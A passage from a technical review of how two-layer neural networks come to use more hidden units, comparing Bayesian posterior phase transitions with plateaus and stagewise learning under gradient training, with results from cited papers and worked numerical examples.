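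*The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a result about algorithms. Its hidden units and output return only the sign of their input, and the student's prior is the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. The posterior again reduces to overlaps, here an h × h matrix, and the paper proves the resulting formula under one technical assumption.

Approximate message passing is a polynomial-time algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of the mean and covariance of the weights attached to each input. In the limit of many inputs, a short set of equations predicts its error exactly. With two hidden units and normally distributed weights, the algorithm reaches the posterior's optimal error, and the units begin to specialise continuously at n/d = 2.04. Ten runs with 10,000 inputs agree with the prediction.

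With many hidden units, the specialised state appears at n/(hd) = 7.17 and dominates the posterior from 7.65. Above 7.65, the best possible error falls towards zero, but message passing stays on the unspecialised plateau, at an error of about 0.28, as long as n/d is below order h². Aubin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm finds the specialised state there, because message passing is widely believed, but not proven, to be the best polynomial-time method for such problems. Their argument gives a reason to expect samplers to miss most of the posterior in this range.

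Message passing can also require more data than the posterior does to identify the teacher when there are only two hidden units. If all the weights are +1 or −1, the posterior concentrates on the teacher at n/d = 1.54, whereas message passing specialises at 1.58 and recovers the teacher completely only at 1.99.

### Hidden layers as wide as the input

So far h has been much smaller than d. If h grows in proportion to d, the number of weights grows as d², and so must the number of observations. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, find two phases in this case. In the first, the student learns the terms of the teacher's function that are linear and quadratic in the inputs, without matching any of the teacher's individual units. They call this phase universal because the error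 does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's incoming weights. In the second, the student's units align with the teacher's.

Wide ReLU networks specialise abruptly. With half as many hidden units as inputs, equal outgoing weights and noise variance 0.1, the transition occurs at n/d² = 5.54, or about 11 observations per weight. The quadratic part of ReLU made specialisation start smoothly in narrow networks, but a wide student can learn that part without aligning its units with the teacher's, so only the higher-order terms favour alignment. With a purely quadratic activation and normally distributed weights, the specialised phase never becomes dominant.

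Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, instead find that the sharp ReLU transition disappears when the teacher's width is a sizeable fraction of d. This is probably because they keep only terms up to second order in the overlaps, which treats ReLU as if it were quadratic. Barbier and colleagues also find no specialisation for quadratic activations.

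Barbier and colleagues checked the ReLU prediction by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 150 inputs, averaging over nine data sets. Chains matched the specialised curve only when they started at the teacher's weights. In other examples, chains that started elsewhere approached the specialised error, but only after a time that seemed to grow exponentially with d. When the outgoing weights follow a continuous distribution, the evidence is inconclusive on whether the specialised state is hard to find.

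### One unit after another

Unequal outgoing weights split the single jump into many. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) order the teacher's units by outgoing weight, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, and give the student these weights. They consider activations with no quadratic part, including odd ones.

Their argument isolates one unit i. What the student does not yet know about the other units acts as extra noise, with a variance equal to the current mean squared error ε. Learning unit i is then a problem with a single unit and a signal-to-noise ratio of

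rᵢ = n vᵢ² / (d(σ² + ε)).

The overlap q between the student's unit and the teacher's is the value that maximises

rᵢ g(q) + q + log(1 − q),

where g(q) is now the average product of the outputs of two units with overlap q, leaving out the activation's linear part. For small q, the last two terms are about −q²/2, while g(q) is of order q³ or smaller. A small overlap therefore never pays, for the same reason as in the sigmoidal committee machine. If g(q) = q³, for example, the overlap stays at zero until rᵢ reaches 1.46 and then jumps to 0.65.

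Units with larger outgoing weights cross the threshold first, so the student learns them one at a time, and the error falls in steps. If vᵢ is proportional to i^(−p) with p above 1/2, the number of learned units grows as (n/d)^(1/(2p)), and the error falls as n^(1/(2p) − 1). With p = 1, learning twice as many units takes four times as much data, and the error falls as 1/√n. Once n is well above h^(2p) d, the student has learned every unit and the error falls as 1/n. In both regimes the error is proportional to the number of weights in the learned units divided by n, much like the λ/n of a regular model.

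This comes closest to a posterior that uses more units as data accumulate. But the units below the threshold keep their outgoing weights and still contribute to every sample's output, so they are not wasted in the earlier sense, although their directions are unrelated to the teacher's. Nguyen and Barbier argue that the data would look the same if a smaller teacher, with only the learnable units, had generated them with more noise.

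The derivation is heuristic. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs with 200 inputs and 100 tanh units match the predicted errors and overlaps, but Nguyen and Barbier started each chain with the learnable units at the teacher's weights. They point out that the runs therefore do not test how many units are learnable.

### Sharp transitions and learning coefficients

In a small fixed network, moving from 10-to-1 odds for one phase to 10-to-1 odds for the other could take almost three times as much data. With many inputs, the free energy difference between the phases grows in proportion to the number of weights. At the jump for many sigmoidal units, the log odds change by about 0.42 per weight for each increase of 1 in log n. With 1,000 weights, the same change in odds takes about 1% more data. Differences between data sets also shrink, but more slowly, as one over the square root of the number of weights.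 The barrier between the phases grows with d, so chains cross it less often, as also happens when n grows in a small network.

We can use this case to test the crossing formula, nΔK = Δλ log n. For large α, E in the specialised state approaches σ²hd/(2n), so nK approaches hd/2, the learning coefficient of a regular model with hd weights. In the unspecialised state, the data determine only the sum of the student's weight vectors, and the free energy contains the term (d/2) log n. So Δλ = (h − 1)d/2. For sigmoidal units, ΔK is 0.015/σ².

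Taken literally, the formula wrongly predicts that the number of observations per weight at the transition keeps rising with log n as inputs are added. The true number stays fixed, and the constants omitted from the formula account for the difference. Each observation constrains any one weight less in a larger network, so the volume penalty per weight is ½ log α instead of ½ log n. With that correction alone, the predicted transition is at α = 171 for large h. Including the remaining constants of the large-α expansion gives 78, reasonably close to the exact 69.1.

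The learning coefficient therefore gives the right form of the penalty even here, but not the constants. The physics calculations supply those only for networks that cannot waste units in most of the ways described earlier. The soft committee machine has no biases, zero-weight units or dead units. Afanah and Rosenow's 2025 calculation includes students with twice as many ReLU units as the teacher, and it again puts the transition near 2π. Those students still have fixed outgoing weights, so they must spread the teacher's function over all their units. These calculations do not determine how the posterior of a network with many inputs would divide between duplicates, zero-weight units and dead units.

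## Gradient training and the order in which units come into use

During training, the error of a small network often stays almost constant for a long time, drops suddenly and levels off again. After each drop, the network may use more hidden units. These stages occur on a fixed dataset, whereas the posterior gains units as data are added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, lists singular learning theory and movement between saddle points as separate explanations of sudden changes in training. To compare them, we first need to know why the error stays almost constant between drops.

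### The plateau at duplicate units

*Dynamics of Learning in MLP* (Amari, Ozeki and colleagues, 2018) analyses a network with two hidden units and a sigmoidal activation very similar to tanh. It describes the network by four quantities: the total outgoing weight A, the weighted average B of the incoming weights, the gap u between the incoming weights, and the split z = (a₂ − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂). The split lies between −1 and 1 when the outgoing weights have the same sign, and equals 1 or −1 when one of them is zero.

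A and B change quickly and settle at the best one-unit network. If the gap is zero at that point, the whole gradient vanishes. Moving outgoing weight between identical units does not change the function, and the remaining error is uncorrelated with every small change that a single unit could make. For a small gap and one input, the average motion is

- rate of change of u = ½ηAH(1 − z²)u
- rate of change of z = −(η/4A)H z(z² + 3)u²

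where η is the learning rate and H is the average of x² tanh″(Bx) times the true function minus the output. Both rates go to zero with u, so the network lingers near duplicates.

The sign of AH determines what happens next, and it is opposite to the sign of C, which determines which duplicates are minima. If AH is positive and the outgoing weights have the same sign, the gap between the two copies grows exponentially and they separate. The gap takes time log(u₁/u₀) / [½ηAH(1 − z²)] to grow from u₀ to u₁. Starting a thousand times closer to the duplicates therefore lengthens the plateau by only about seven growth times, where one growth time is the time the gap takes to grow by a factor of e.

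If AH is negative, the gap shrinks and the network settles at a local minimum, which exact gradient descent never leaves. Training on one observation at a time adds noise, which makes z drift. Once |z| passes 1, the outgoing weights have opposite signs and the gap starts to grow. The drift is very slow when the gap is small, so this kind of plateau can last much longer.

The average motion can also carry the network past |z| = 1 before the gap closes. Dividing one equation by the other gives the path. With outgoing weights of 0.1 and 1.9, for example, the network passes |z| = 1 if the gap is above about 0.21, and otherwise stops where the two units are duplicates.

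When one unit is enough to reproduce the truth, H shrinks as the gap u closes, and u changes at a rate of order u³. The gap then falls as one over the square root of training time. It closes this slowly because the error near duplicate units grows only as u⁴, and the same flatness gives duplicates their low learning coefficient.

Washino and Takahashi, in *On the analysis of singularity structure in learning*, trained a small tanh network on 30 observations of 0.25 tanh(0.2x) + 0.25 tanh(0.4x), with noise of standard deviation 0.05. They held A and B at their true values and trained only the gap and the split, using ADAM, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter. All four runs in their first experiment began with a gap of 0.15:

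| Starting outgoing weights | Result after 140 rounds |
|---|---|
| −0.25 and 0.75 | stays at duplicates |
| −0.20 and 0.70 | stays at duplicates |
| −0.125 and 0.625 | plateau near a zero outgoing weight, then the true function |
| −0.075 and 0.575 | plateau near a zero outgoing weight, then the true function |

The true units have outgoing weights of the same sign, so the local minima are the duplicates with opposite signs. The first two runs ended at these minima. According to the path formula, the third run should have stopped too, but the formula assumes plain gradient descent on the original weights.

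The posterior would barely distinguish these results. The duplicates differ from the true function by only about 0.007 in root mean square, so 30 observations give nΔK = 0.3. Whether a run used one unit or two depended on its starting weights.

The attracting duplicates arise partly because the network has a single output. With two or more outputs, each hidden unit has several outgoing weights, and the proportions in which two copies divide them generally differ between outputs. The output errors then make the copies diverge, and Amari and colleagues show that the attracting region disappears. Plateaus remain in their simulations with 1,000 inputs, though the plateau is milder with two outputs. Their analysis does not cover ReLU.

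### Units that grow from small weights

Many studies of learning in stages start from weights close to zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain why a wide network can then behave like a narrow one. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal. A tanh or ReLU unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. In a ReLU network, two units whose weights are positive multiples of each other also keep the same ratio. A network that starts close to one of these arrangements learns much as the narrower network would and approaches the narrower network's best solution, which is usually a saddle of the wider network's loss. Small deviations from the arrangement then grow until another unit comes into use.

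This sequence requires the deviations to grow so that they add only one or a few effective units at a time. Zhang and colleagues argue that tanh networks probably do not generally meet this condition. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the units' incoming weights all turn towards one direction but have different lengths. These units are not duplicates, and their functions become different as they grow. A tanh network can therefore start using several units without first stopping at the best one-unit network.

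Wu and colleagues give a more exact account for ReLU networks with one output. For each unit, the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared outgoing weight stays constant during gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. If all the weights start near zero, the incoming length and the size of the outgoing weight therefore stay almost equal. A unit that could let the network leave a saddle has zero outgoing weight, so in the limit of vanishing starting weights its incoming weights must be zero too. In that limit, the network approaches only saddles that contain a unit with all its weights at zero. It leaves them when small active units grow, never by separating large duplicate units as the two-unit sigmoidal network does.

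The experiment trained 50 ReLU units on five observations, with starting weights of about 0.000005. The units first turned towards a few common directions while their weights stayed tiny. One group grew at about epoch 42,000 and a second at about epoch 152,000, and the loss dropped sharply each time. The run then reached a third plateau, at a local minimum. Units that were dead, meaning off for all five inputs, never moved. The directions that make a unit dead cover 1.74 radians, or 28% of the circle, so we would expect about 14 of the 50 units to start dead.

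Whether a posterior would also use both groups may depend on the noise variance. The squares of the five target values add up to 0.19, so with noise variance 1, even a perfect fit improves the log likelihood by less than 0.1 over a network that always outputs zero. With noise variance 0.01, the improvement could be as large as 9.5, enough for the fit to affect the posterior substantially. Training minimised the squared error without using a noise variance, so its stages would have been the same in either case.

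### A proof for orthogonal data

Proving that training goes from saddle to saddle all the way to the end is difficult. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes earlier proofs for linear networks and for nonlinear networks with special training data, and calls the general problem open. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, prove it for a two-layer ReLU network without biases under four main assumptions:

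- The n inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so there must be at least n input dimensions.
- Each unit's outgoing weight has the same size α as its incoming weight vector, with a random sign and direction.
- Training follows gradient flow, and α goes to zero.
- Every observation has at least one unit that is active on it and has an outgoing weight of the right sign.

A random unit meets the last condition for a given observation with probability 1/4, so the probability that none of m units meets it is (3/4)^m. With 64 observations and 30 units, the chance that at least one observation has no unit meeting the condition is about 1%. The required width therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of observations.

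The theorem describes each stage explicitly. While a unit is small, its weights grow exponentially at the rate

(1/n) √(Σ yᵢ²),

where the sum covers the observations that the network does not yet fit, on which the unit is active and whose sign matches its outgoing weight. The first unit to reach ordinary size quickly fits all these observations and then stops changing. Other units that were active on some of them continue to grow, but more slowly. The time between stages is proportional to log(1/α), and in the limit exactly one unit comes into use at each jump.

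In their main experiment, Town and colleagues trained six units on 64 observations with positive labels, starting from weights of size e^(−500). We can estimate the length of the first plateau from the growth rate. A unit active on half the observations, with labels of typical size 1, grows at a rate of √32/64, or 0.088. It reaches ordinary size after a time of 500/0.088, or about 570,000 steps at the learning rate of 0.01. The first drop came at about step 507,000, and all the drops came at the times the theory predicted from the data and starting weights. Starting from e^(−250) would have roughly halved the wait.

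Yet a single ReLU unit can fit all 64 of these observations exactly, because the inputs are perpendicular and the labels positive. Training uses more units because each one starts switched off for about half the inputs and stays off for them. The number of units in use therefore depends on the random starting directions of the weights as well as the data.

Town and colleagues' second theorem limits the size of the weights instead of the number of units. For bounded labels, the squared length of the final weight vector is at most a constant times the smallest squared length of any weight vector that fits the data. The solution with the smallest weights needs only two units, one for positive labels and one for negative. Gradient flow reaches it only in networks whose width grows exponentially with n, where some unit is likely to start active on all the points with positive labels and another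 on all the points with negative labels.

### The same network under sampling and training

Take the ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and all biases, and suppose that the truth needs both units and ΔK = 0.005. The posterior and gradient training can each go from one unit to two, but for different reasons:

| | Posterior | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the second unit into use | more observations, about 2,330 by the crossing formula | more steps on the same observations |
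| Doubling the noise variance | doubles the number of observations needed | leaves the average gradient unchanged |
| Starting weights | have no effect | determine how long the plateau lasts and which units can grow |
| Return to one unit | happens if we remove enough data | does not happen at fixed data, because it would raise the loss |
| A dead unit | its weights can vary freely, and settings where it is active gain mass when the data support them | has zero gradient and stays dead |

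The last row matters even in such a small network. If training starts from standard normal weights and biases, each unit is dead on the input square with probability 0.11, so at least one of the two is dead in about 21% of runs. These runs never use more than one unit, even with a million observations. Shrinking all the starting weights and biases by the same factor doesn't help, because it leaves each boundary where it was. Starting with zero biases helps, because every boundary then passes through the middle of the square.

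A sampler can bring a dead unit back, because the unit's weights can drift until it switches on for some inputs.

Some features of the true function affect both training time and the sample size the posterior needs. Duplicate units separate at a rate proportional to the error of the best one-unit network. When the true function has two similar tanh units without biases, that error is proportional to the square of the separation between them. Halving a small separation therefore makes the plateau about four times as long, while the posterior needs sixteen times as much data, ignoring logarithms in both cases. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines* likewise finds that gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry between units when the teacher's weight vectors are more correlated.

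### Similar order, different mechanisms

The best evidence for a link between gradient training from small weights and the posterior is that both tend to use few units first and to pick up large contributions to the function before small ones. In the wide networks of Nguyen and Barbier, the posterior learns units with larger outgoing weights first. In the ReLU networks of Town and colleagues, the units that can remove the most error grow fastest. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* models the optimiser's path as an idealised Bayesian learning process and tests the resulting predictions in trained networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), however, describes the connection between the Bayesian theory and stages in ordinary training as conjectural.

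Noise in training could connect it more directly to the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* derives a long-run distribution for stochastic gradient descent that resembles the posterior but also depends on which regions training can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) cites growing evidence that networks move to more singular weights at similar loss, and studies how noise can move weights among solutions with zero loss. Its theory does not cover ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic. A long-run distribution does not determine the order in which a single run visits different regions.

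The main argument against a link is that a saddle can delay training even when the region around it holds almost none of the posterior. In the two-unit tanh example with ΔK = 0.005 and Δλ = 1/2, the crossing formula gives odds for the one-unit phase of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at n = 10,000. The average gradient does not depend on n, so a run that passes near the best one-unit network still stays there as long as it would with 100 observations. At n = 100, the same formula gives odds of 6 to 1 for one unit, but gradient descent can still leave the plateau and use two.

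Changing the optimiser can remove plateaus in training without changing the posterior, which depends only on the data, the prior and the model. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which makes steps larger in directions where the weights hardly affect the function. When two units are nearly identical, this offsets the vanishing gradient, and Amari and colleagues show that the network passes through such regions at a finite speed. *Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines* also finds that plateaus become extremely severe when the best weights lie close to a singularity, and that natural gradient descent removes them.
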